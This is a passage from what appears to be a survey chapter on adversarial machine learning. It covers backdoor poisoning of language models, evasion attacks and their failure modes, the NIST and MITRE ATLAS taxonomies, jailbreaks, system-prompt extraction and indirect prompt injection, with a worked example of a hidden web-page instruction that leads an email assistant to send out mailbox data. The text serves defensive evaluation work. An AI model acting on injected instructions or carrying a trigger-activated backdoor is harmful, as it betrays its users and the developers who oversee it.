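The same pattern appeared in two other settings. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more poisoned samples when it saw many at once, perhaps because it has to update its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times. In the second, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train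 a model on examples of good answers. A trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data. Another likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behavior the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to spoil the model's ordinary answers wouldn't have this advantage, because the poisoned documents would have to compete with clean text on the same subjects. A threat model for backdoors should therefore state the attacker's limit as a number of poisoned documents, though a share of the training data may still be the better limit for attacks on ordinary answers.

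The figure of 250 documents is specific to this experiment. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one may need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to larger models is an extrapolation. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had inserted it. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a product.

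*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) follows backdoors through those later stages in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It tests a harder goal, making the model produce a harmful output when it works with a computer's command line. One kind of poison declared the behaviour and another demonstrated it. With the first kind, the trigger worked on the largest model in 1.1% of tests after initial training, 16.2% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 12.5% after two further stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning. The smallest model ended at 1.3%. The second kind of poison almost never worked at any size. Results also varied widely between repetitions, with the largest model's final rate ranging from 1.9% to 22.4% over three runs.

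## Simulating the attack and measuring the damage

The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability define a search problem, which is to find the change permitted by Φ(D_c) that maximises A(D′_c, θ). After solving it by computer, the designer runs the classifier on the altered samples, or trains it on them, and measures how much worse it performs.

### Searching for the worst input

In an evasion attack the altered samples don't affect one another, so Biggio and Roli optimise them one at a time. For an image x of true class k, the error-generic problem is

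maximise over x′: [ max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) ] − f_k(x′)

subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

The first line is the objective from the lock example, and the second adds the distance limit and the box constraint. An attacker who can't see the real scores f uses her surrogate's scores instead and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

An image has far too many possible alterations to try them all, so most attacks follow the gradient. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, reduce these attacks to one general procedure:

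1. Choose a starting point, such as the original image or a slightly randomised copy.
2. If the target has no usable gradient, choose a surrogate.
3. Compute the gradient and take a step that improves the objective.
4. If the step broke a limit, move the image back to a permitted point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, then return the best image found along the way.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the attacker may change each by at most 0.1. The gradient points toward brightening the first and darkening the second. One step of 0.08 gives 0.58 and 0.42. A second gives 0.66 and 0.34, which exceeds the limit, so the attack moves the pixels back to 0.6 and 0.4. The standard version of this method is projected gradient descent, or PGD.

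Following the gradient doesn't guarantee finding the most damaging image. The search can stop at an image that does more damage than any similar one, even when a very different image within the limits would do much more. A simulated attack therefore shows that an attacker can do at least the measured amount of damage. That amount is the most an attacker can do only if the search found the true maximum.

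### Training inside the attacker's problem

A poisoner has to predict what the model will learn from her data, which puts one optimisation inside another:

maximise over D′_c in Φ(D_c): L(D_val, w*)

where w* minimises L_train(D_tr ∪ D′_c, w).

The second line is ordinary training, in which the learning algorithm finds the weights w* that minimise its training objective, L_train, on the clean data D_tr and the poison D′_c together. The first line measures the loss of those weights on clean validation data, L(D_val, w*). The poison can affect this loss only by changing w*.

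A very small model makes the two levels visible. Suppose a detector learns one number, w, the usual length of a packet, by minimising the sum of squared differences from its training packets. The clean packets have lengths of 1, 2 and 3 (in hundreds of bytes), so w is 2. The attacker may add one packet of length x_c, up to 10. Training then gives

w* = (1 + 2 + 3 + x_c) / 4.

If the validation packets also have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, the loss without poison is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A poison packet of length 10 moves w* to 4 and raises the loss to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, which is the most damage the attacker can do.

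Few models have such a formula for w*. But the slope of the training objective is zero at the minimum, and the attacker can use that condition to work out how w* shifts when she moves a poisoned sample. In the example, w* shifts by a quarter of a unit for each unit added to x_c. She multiplies this rate by the effect of w* on the validation loss to get a gradient, and follows it as in evasion. Each step requires retraining the model, so poisoning takes much more computation to simulate than evasion. The calculation is also unstable for deep networks. The back-gradient method of Muñoz-González and co-workers avoids it by running the training procedure in reverse and tracking how each step depended on the poison.

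### Two filters under the same attack

A spam filter that uses only six words is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose two such filters each add up the weights of the words in a message, subtract 0.5, and mark the message as spam if the result is above zero. Filter A gives the six words weights of 3, 0.5, 0.5, −2.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Filter B gives the first three words 1.25 each and the last three −1.25 each. The absolute weights sum to 7.5 in both filters. A spam message that contains only the first three of these words scores 3.5 on filter A and 3.25 on filter B, so both filters catch it.

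The first spammer knows the weights and, as before, changes the heaviest words first.

| Words changed | Score on filter A | Score on filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 (first word disguised) | 2.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 (fourth word added) | 0.75 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Filter A fails after two changes and filter B after three. An ordinary test on this message would have slightly favoured filter A, because filter A gives the message the higher score.

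A second spammer can't see filter A's weights, and his surrogate ranks its words wrongly. He disguises the second word, then the third, then the first. The score falls from 3.5 to 3.0, 2.5 and then −0.5, so he needs three changes. He also needs three against filter B, since all its words count equally. A designer who simulated only the second spammer would conclude that the filters are equally secure and miss filter A's weakness.

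### A data set with attacks in it

One altered message is an illustration. To measure a filter's performance, the designer needs a whole data set with a realistic mixture of attacked and ordinary samples. Biggio and colleagues describe how to build one in their 2014 framework paper. They give each sample a class Y (legitimate or malicious), a marker a that is true if the attacker has manipulated the sample, and features X. The probability of a sample is then

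p(X, Y, a) = p(Y) · p(a | Y) · p(X | Y, a).

The designer uses the factor p(Y) to set the proportion of malicious samples, p(a | Y) to set the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X | Y, a) to describe what the samples look like. Samples that the attacker does not manipulate keep the distribution of the original collection, so the stationarity assumption still holds for them.

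To build a training or test set, the designer repeats the following steps for each sample:

1. Draw a class from p(Y).
2. Draw the marker from p(a | Y) for that class.
3. Draw the features from p(X | Y, a). If no formula exists for this distribution, pick a sample at random from a prepared pool and leave it in the pool, so that it can come up again.

In the third step, the designer prepares the attack pool with any simulation that suits the application, such as the word-changing attack on spam. Suppose he wants 1,000 test messages, 60% of them spam, and assumes that spammers have rewritten 30% of the spam. On average, he will draw 400 legitimate messages, 420 ordinary spam messages and 180 rewritten ones. If the filter catches 98% of the ordinary spam and 40% of the rewritten spam, it catches 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 40% = 80.6% of all spam.

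The designer can therefore make the simulated threat worse by letting the spammer change more words or rewrite a larger share of the spam. The model also extends to several simultaneous attacks, with one marker for each. In some poisoning attacks, the attacker chooses each sample in response to the current training set. For these, the designer instead draws all the classes and markers first, then fills in the untouched samples, and finally adds the attack samples one by one.

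### Three experiments from 2014

Biggio and colleagues used this procedure on a spam filter, a login system and the intrusion detector described earlier.

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that the attacker alters | Test data | Test data | Training data |
| Share of malicious samples manipulated | All | All | All |
| Source of the attack samples | Spam with up to n_max words changed | Impostors' scores, with one replaced by a genuine user's | Byte frequencies of real intrusions |
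| Attack strength | Number of changed words | Which of the two traits the impostor fakes | Share of poisoned training data |

The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate messages and 50,000 spam messages. Because a filter's threshold can be strict or lenient, the researchers measured performance over a range of thresholds. They plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, and took the area under the curve up to the point where the filter blocks 10% of legitimate mail. With 30 to 50 words changed, this area was zero for every filter, so no threshold in the range caught any spam.

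The login system compares a user's face and fingerprint with stored records of the person the user claims to be. Each comparison produces a score, and the system accepts the user if the two scores together are sufficiently more likely for a genuine user than for an impostor. Designers commonly believed such a system was hard to fool because an impostor would have to fake both traits.

Biggio and colleagues tested this belief with scores from 517 people. Making fake fingerprints is laborious, so they assumed a perfect fake, which scores exactly as the real finger or face would. They simulated an attack by replacing an impostor's face or fingerprint score with the genuine user's. They used a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and, without attacks, 0.1% of impostors. The system accepted 10% of impostors who faked a face and about 70% of those who faked a fingerprint.

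One fake can be enough because the system treats the two scores as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose the faked fingerprint score is 5,000 times as likely for a genuine user as for an impostor, while the impostor's own face score is 100 times as likely for an impostor as for a genuine user. The combined ratio is 5,000 / 100 = 50 in favour of a genuine user, so the system accepts the impostor at any threshold below 50. The figures of 10% and 70% assume perfect fakes, which the researchers say may be too pessimistic. A poorer fake would produce a lower score and do less damage.

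In the intrusion experiment, one detector fell behind at about 1% poison and the other held up until about 30%. Knowing how the data were built helps to interpret these results. With 20,000 clean packets, 1% poison is only about 200 packets. At the maximum of 50%, the training set contained 20,000 attack packets drawn from a pool of 205, so each appeared nearly 100 times. The test set contained the same 205 intrusions. The simulated attacker therefore poisoned the detector with exact copies of the traffic she planned to send, and an attacker whose plans changed later would presumably gain less.

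Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that all such results depend on the data used. Their framework also gives only general guidance on simulating attacks, so the designer has to supply the details for each application.

### Security evaluation curves

The spam and intrusion experiments measured performance at several attack strengths, and plotting these results produces a security evaluation curve. The value at zero strength is the result of an ordinary test. The curves of two classifiers can cross, as those of the two intrusion detectors did. To choose between them, the designer then has to judge which strengths real attackers are likely to reach.

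For an evasion attack on images, the curve follows from the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Let d_x be that change for image x, or zero if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. The accuracy under attacks of size ε is then

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d_x > ε.

Suppose the model misclassifies five of ten images after a change of size 1 and the other five only after a change of size 9. The curve shows that accuracy is already down to 50% at size 4. Someone who saw only the average, 5, might think the model was safe at that size.

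Biggio and Roli object to tests that report only the smallest successful changes, partly because an average hides such cases. They prefer maximum-confidence attacks, in which the attacker uses her whole allowance of changes to push the score as far as possible into the wrong class. A minimal attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes. On filter A, it stops after two changed words, with a score of −2.0, while a maximum-confidence attacker who may change three words reaches −2.5. The extra margin helps if the real filter differs slightly from the one she studied. High-confidence attacks transfer better between models, and Carlini and Wagner used them to break several defences that had withstood minimal ones.

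Later work by the same group shows that minimal changes are still useful for measurement. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues build complete security evaluation curves from the smallest change that each attack finds on each image. This works when the attacker can test her images on the real model, because she needs no safety margin. Biggio and Roli's objection applies to tests that reduce those distances to an average, and to attackers who must work from a surrogate model.

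### When the simulated attack fails

A curve shows only the damage from the attack the designer ran. If that attack works badly, the curve stays high and the model looks secure. Gradient masking often caused this in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, and they distinguish several ways it happens.

A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as compressing the image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues run the image through the whole defence, but calculate the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient changes direction each time. For these, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed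 an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero. In a third group of defences, the input passes through so many repeated calculations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Besides black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a failed attack:

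- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack does not.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- A much larger allowance doesn't make the attack more successful.

The last two are visible on a security evaluation curve. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one of another class, so a curve that levels off above zero means the search has failed.

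Athalye and colleagues also recommend testing a defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and restricted only by the threat model. Such attacks did not defeat every defence. Adversarial training of the kind developed by Madry and co-workers still gave 47% accuracy on small colour images under attack, and they could not disprove its designers' claims.

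### Six failures and their alarms

Detailed guidelines alone did not solve the problem. According to Pintor and colleagues, researchers later found that 13 defences published after the guidelines appeared were again less robust than claimed. Pintor and colleagues therefore wrote tests that check the attack itself, much as programmers test software. Each test flags one kind of failure.

| What went wrong | What sets off the alarm | Repair |
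|---|---|---|
| The model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation produces an error | Substitute an approximate gradient |
| The gradient is too noisy | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| The program returns the wrong image | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
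| The attack stopped too early | The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the surrogate but not the target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The search is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the function that the attack optimises |

For the fourth alarm, "noticeably" means at least 1% of the loss's total range. If the loss fell from 5 to 1 during the attack and was at 1.4 with ten steps left, the last ten steps account for 0.4 / 4 = 10% of the range, so the alarm goes off.

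The third failure is a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the final image even if that image no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had.

They tried the method on seven defences, with 100 test images for each, and compared accuracy under the original attack with accuracy under the repaired attack.

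| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% |

Some repairs were simple. For ensemble diversity, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 was enough. Deep neural rejection adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, and the original attack sometimes got trapped there. Angelo Sotgiu, a co-author of *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed that defense with his co-workers.

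Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had already exposed their faulty evaluations. The results therefore show that the alarms detect known mistakes, but not how common such mistakes are. No alarm went off for two sound evaluations included as a check. The researchers then examined six newer models with reported accuracies under attack of roughly 50% to 90%. The alarm for a stuck search went off for all six, on between two and ten of the ten images tested. This casts doubt on the reported accuracies, but Pintor and colleagues did not produce a stronger attack to show how far off those accuracies were.

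The last two repairs in the list of alarms still require human ingenuity, because nobody has automated the design of attacks tailored to a new defence. The absence of alarms doesn't prove that a model is robust, because an attack can fail for reasons nobody has identified yet.

### Testing the attacks themselves

Since a single attack may fail, designers often run several and count an image as broken if any succeeds. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, does this without requiring users to choose any settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of two versions of PGD that track their own progress, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses only queries. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench,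 a public ranking of robust models.

A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but it may not include the best attack for a particular model. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, all but eight of them new. When they tested these on seven data sets, the best attack depended on the data, the limits in the threat model, and whether the model had undergone adversarial training. They conclude that researchers should choose attacks to suit the application and consider more than the few commonly used.

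Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks fairly. Earlier comparisons had used different models and given some attacks far more computing time than others. AttackBench gives every attack the same models and number of queries, counting each gradient calculation as a query. It also records the best image each attack finds, which corrects the programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues discovered.

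The benchmark scores each attack by comparing its security evaluation curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. The score, called local optimality, is

ξ = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the size at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. Both areas run from zero to ε₀. Suppose a model classifies three unaltered images correctly, and the smallest changes found by any attack are 1, 2 and 4, so that ε₀ is 4. The area under the best curve is the average of these, about 2.33. Another attack needs changes of 2, 2 and 6. Since only the part up to 4 counts, its area is (2 + 2 + 4) / 3, or about 2.67. Its score is (4 − 2.67) / (4 − 2.33) = 0.8. A perfect match with the best curve scores 1.

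*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for 102 attack implementations on nine networks. Four methods consistently did better than the rest, but results also depended on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, one of those four scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. These gaps often came from details such as the number of restarts or the loss function. A designer who used the second library could therefore greatly overestimate a model's robustness.

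AttackBench can only identify the best of the attacks it tests, so if a new defence defeats all of them for the same reason, those attacks can still receive high scores. Such a benchmark helps a designer choose a reliable standard attack, but it doesn't replace an attack designed for the specific defence.

### Defences that outgrow the standard attack

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a defence that exploits the attack's objective function by adding "dummy" classes to the model's outputs. A standard error-generic attack raises the score of the closest wrong class, which the defence ensures is a dummy. Suppose the true class scores 5, the dummy 4.8 and every real wrong class less than 1. The attack pushes the image into the dummy class and stops, but the defender doesn't count that answer as an error. AutoAttack and similar tools therefore overestimate the model's robustness.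 In the threat model's terms, the objective function A no longer measures what the attacker wants, so the designer has to exclude the dummies from the wrong classes that count as success.

Privacy research has had the same problem, because model inversion attacks often follow gradients too. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had used fixed attacks and settings to test defences that change those gradients. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more private information. Some of these defences had also seemed to escape a trade-off in which models that resist evasion better leak more about their training data, but they fitted it much better when tested with the adapted attacks.

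Adaptive testing is harder still for language models, where, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human attackers often do better than automated ones.

A stronger attack doesn't correct every measurement error, however. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a component added to a language model to make it refuse harmful requests. The attack, the prompts and the method of judging answers were all held constant, but the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, depending only on which text the researchers fed into one of its internal inputs. Threat models usually specify what the attacker can see, but this result also depended on what information the defence received during the test. For a measurement to hold after release, the test has to give the defence only the information it will have in use.

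## The NIST and MITRE taxonomies and attacks on generative models

The Cagliari framework originally dealt with programs that sort inputs into classes, such as spam filters, face-recognition locks and malware detectors. Large language models generate text, and companies now connect them to mailboxes, databases and web browsers so that their output can trigger actions. Two American organisations maintain references covering attacks on both kinds of system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATLAS.

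### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) offers a common vocabulary for voluntary use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, work at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. The report replaced guidelines from January 2024. According to a NIST bulletin, the main changes were a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks.

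The March 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. A presentation by Vassilev describes the report as "maintained annually" but lists only the 2023 and 2025 editions, followed by an undated "e202X". Since June 2025, NIST's page for the report has carried a notice about an error on the first page of the index, which a later revision may correct.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Predictive AI assigns classes or estimates numbers, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Attackers can poison either kind during training or attack it after release.

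Generative models have a longer training stage. A developer first trains a general model, often on text from the public internet, then fine-tunes it. Another company may fine-tune it again and build a product on it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that separate organisations often carry out these steps, so a weakness introduced at one can appear in the products of many others.

Three of the four goals are familiar: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The fourth, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI. The attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's output, such as a refusal to give dangerous advice, and a prompt that does this is called a jailbreak.

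The lists of capabilities for the two kinds of system overlap only in part.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training samples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs after release | Yes | Not listed |
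| Label limit | Add training samples without choosing their labels | Yes | Not listed |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Yes | Not listed |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use | Not listed | Yes |

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box for both kinds of system. Their white-box attacker also knows about any defences, so white-box attacks include the adaptive attacks that Athalye and colleagues recommended.

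### What NIST inherited and what it added

The three older goals match the security violations of the Berkeley papers, and the division between training and deployment corresponds to the Berkeley axis called influence. Biggio and Roli also describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Vassilev and colleagues wanted a standard terminology that unifies earlier schemes, and they don't claim to have invented these distinctions. For gray-box attackers, they refer to the FAIL model of Suciu and co-workers.

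Biggio and Roli's grid had no entry for attacks on availability through test data. NIST lists energy-latency attacks in that category. The attacker sends inputs that make a neural network do far more computation than usual, which slows the service for other users. Query access is enough to carry out the attack.

NIST also moves feedback from the attacker's knowledge, where Biggio and co-workers had placed it in 2014, to the attacker's capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues describe different degrees of query access. For example, a service may let users adjust how random the output is, or may return the probability of each word along with the text. The taxonomy therefore distinguishes the intruder who can photograph herself at the lock all night from the one who gets a single try.

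Privacy attacks on generative models can target more than the training data, because these models also receive confidential information when they are used. A developer usually gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which may be a trade secret. A product may also give the model a customer's documents along with the question. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and data set.

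The NIST taxonomy also drops the separate axes for whether the attacker singles out particular victims and whether they need one particular wrong output, although "targeted poisoning" remains as a class of attack. It has no equivalent of attack strength either. An attacker who controls 1% of the training data and one who controls 40% both have "training data control", yet in the network intrusion experiment that difference determined which detector was safer. Designers can use the taxonomy to check that they haven't forgotten a class of attack, but it doesn't define an objective to maximise or the constraints on the attacker, so a simulation still needs A and Φ.

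### MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods

ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalogue of how intruders behave inside company networks. Each column is a tactic, which is a goal the attacker has at some stage of an operation, and lists the techniques that serve it. Case studies trace whole attacks through the columns. A threat model in Biggio and Roli's sense describes one attacker of one system, whereas ATLAS collects steps that many attackers have taken or could take.

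MITRE ATLAS had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in its release of 27 May 2026, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues a release every month, so these numbers date quickly. The catalogue had 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021, according to MITRE ATLAS's notes for that month, and 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Much of the recent growth came from a project in which companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike helped to write entries. The counts therefore measure how much people have documented and are weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

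Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, including initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration (carrying data out). The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers ways of gaining access to a model, from public queries to possession of its weights, and "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation such as training a surrogate model or crafting an altered input.

In 2020, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems with permission, set out to fool an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Biggio and Roli would describe this as an integrity violation by an attacker with a surrogate model. ATLAS records the sequence of steps, so defenders can look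 for points where the attack might have been detected.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the catalogue as drawing on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The Microsoft case was an exercise, so CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems" is too strong. Since September 2025, each technique has had a maturity level that grades the evidence for its use. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A designer with little time can filter the matrix by this level.

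ATLAS also covers attacks on the platforms around a model, which Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out of the NIST taxonomy and assign to ordinary cybersecurity. For example, an intruder might steal an employee's password, find the server that holds the model's weights and copy them. ATLAS includes all of these steps, though at most the last is adversarial machine learning.

### One hidden instruction under three schemes

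Suppose a company offers an assistant that can read web pages and its user's email. The user asks it to summarise a page in which the page's owner has hidden an instruction for the assistant to send him something from the mailbox. The assistant can't reliably distinguish the text it should summarise from the instructions it should follow, and it complies. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the attacker is the person typing to the model, whereas here the attacker is a third party and the person typing is often the victim.

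Under Biggio and Roli's scheme, the page owner's goal is a privacy violation, and the attack is error-specific because only one kind of action achieves that goal. It is targeted if he wrote the page for one person and indiscriminate if any visitor's assistant would suffice. He probably knows little about the model, so the attack is black-box, though he could test it on a surrogate model first. He alters test data, and Φ contains any text he can publish on his page.

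That is a usable description, but the attack does not fit well in any cell of their grid. The cell for privacy and test data contains model stealing and model inversion, which extract secrets from the model. Here the secret is in a mailbox that the model can open, and the attacker gets it by making the model misbehave. That looks more like evasion, which is in the integrity column.

In NIST's terms, this is an attack on a deployed generative system by an attacker with resource control. The index has an entry for indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and another, under privacy, for compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039). Together they describe the case closely, and even include the example of a model inside an email program that forwards messages to an attacker. They don't specify whether the page was meant for one person or for everybody, or how often the attack must succeed to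 be worthwhile for the attacker.

ATLAS divides the attack into steps. The owner prepares the page (resource development), the assistant acts on the hidden sentence (execution) and the data is sent out (exfiltration). Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* names two entries that fit, prompt injection (AML.T0051) and "AI Agent Clickbait" (AML.T0100), which covers pages and documents designed to steer an assistant's decisions. Seeing the steps separately helps a defender find several places to intervene, for instance by checking outgoing messages even if nothing stops the injection. But a technique number doesn't describe an attacker in enough detail to simulate one, and it doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. Two systems can both be open to AML.T0051 even if one fails in half of all attempts and the other in one of a thousand.

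| | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Who the victims are, which output the attacker needs, what he knows, which text he controls | That a third party attacks through the user's own request, and that the secret lies outside the model |
| NIST | The third party, the connected mailbox, the stage | Attack strength, and whether the attacker singles out a victim |
| ATLAS | The order of steps, links to recorded cases, places to intervene | Any measure of how easily the attack succeeds |

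### Where the older scheme strains

Two position papers from 2025 argue that language models have made adversarial machine learning problems harder. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues note that progress was slow even on the well-defined toy problem of small changes to images. They consider attacks on language models less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues share this concern in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They use an established cybersecurity taxonomy to define how the new threat models differ from earlier ones, and want researchers to split the problem into measurable parts.

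Part of the difficulty is defining the attacker's objective function for a generative model. For an image with true class k, the attacker maximises the margin by which the score of a wrong class exceeds that of k. A request to summarise a report has no single correct answer corresponding to k, since thousands of different summaries would be good. A summary that leaves out an awkward paragraph may be a fair choice or what the attacker wanted, so a program cannot apply "any wrong output" as a definition of the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that makes a system suppress certain sources or give subtly altered answers, and say the user may not notice anything wrong.

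Text also lacks a distance measure that matches differences in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. Some attacks on language models respect a limit, such as keeping the prompt's perplexity low so that the prompt doesn't look like gibberish. That might help the prompt get past a filter, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Small image changes were easy to score because they left the correct answer unchanged.

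A deeper difference is that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A spammer could lower a message's spam score by adding the word "meeting", but no wording could make the filter do anything other than score messages. Text on a page that a language model reads can replace the task the model was given. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

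Agents also complicate the way designers simulate attacks. Biggio and Roli could optimise evasion samples one at a time because the samples didn't affect one another. An agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a model and carries out the actions the model chooses, includes the result of each action in the next prompt, so one malicious page can influence everything the agent does afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a malicious email might instruct a model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, spreading from one assistant to the next like a worm. The attack itself then increases the number of altered inputs, so designers can't use that number as a limit on the attack.

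Harm is hardest to score when the goal is misuse. A jailbreaker may want instructions for something dangerous, but whether a reply would help depends on its accuracy, the attacker's skill and what the attacker could find elsewhere. Attackers who search for prompts automatically need a number to maximise, so some use a proxy, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure", although a reply that begins this way can still be useless.

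Researchers who test defences often use another model to judge the replies, and its mistakes distort the measured attack success rate. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones will flag 9 + 9 = 18, so the measured rate is nearly double the true one. If a defence cuts the harmful replies to 2, the same judge will flag about 1.8 + 9.8, or roughly 12, so the defence appears to reduce harmful replies by about a third when it actually reduces them by four fifths.

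Misuse also changes who is harmed. The older attack goals harm the system's owner or its legitimate users, whereas a person who obtains dangerous advice from a model harms someone who may never have heard of it. If the model is openly released, he can also fine-tune a copy until it no longer refuses his requests. The copy runs on his own computer and does what he wants, and no security evaluation curve for the model's other users would show a problem.

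### The case for keeping goal, knowledge and capability

Not all of these difficulties count against the framework. The missing distance limit is more of a problem for the conventions of image research than for Biggio and Roli's framework. Gilmer and co-workers had already listed spam and malware among the attacks that can use any input with the right content, and Φ can describe the set of such inputs without using a distance.

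The hidden instruction fits the older notation too, once the designer separates the parts of the input by who writes them. Let s be the developer's instructions, u the user's request and r the text of the page. The attacker controls r alone, and he wants some action a*, such as sending a message from the mailbox to his address. His problem is

maximise over r′ in Φ: the average over u of Pr[a* | s, u, r′].

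The score is an average over requests because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Suppose users make three requests equally often, and a page triggers the action in 60% of attempts when they ask for a summary, 30% when they ask for a price and never when they ask for a translation. The page's score is 30%. A program can check whether the message went out, so no judge has to decide whether the text was harmful. AgentDojo, one of the public benchmarks that Vassilev and colleagues list, similarly measures whether data returned by an agent's tools can divert the agent to a malicious task.

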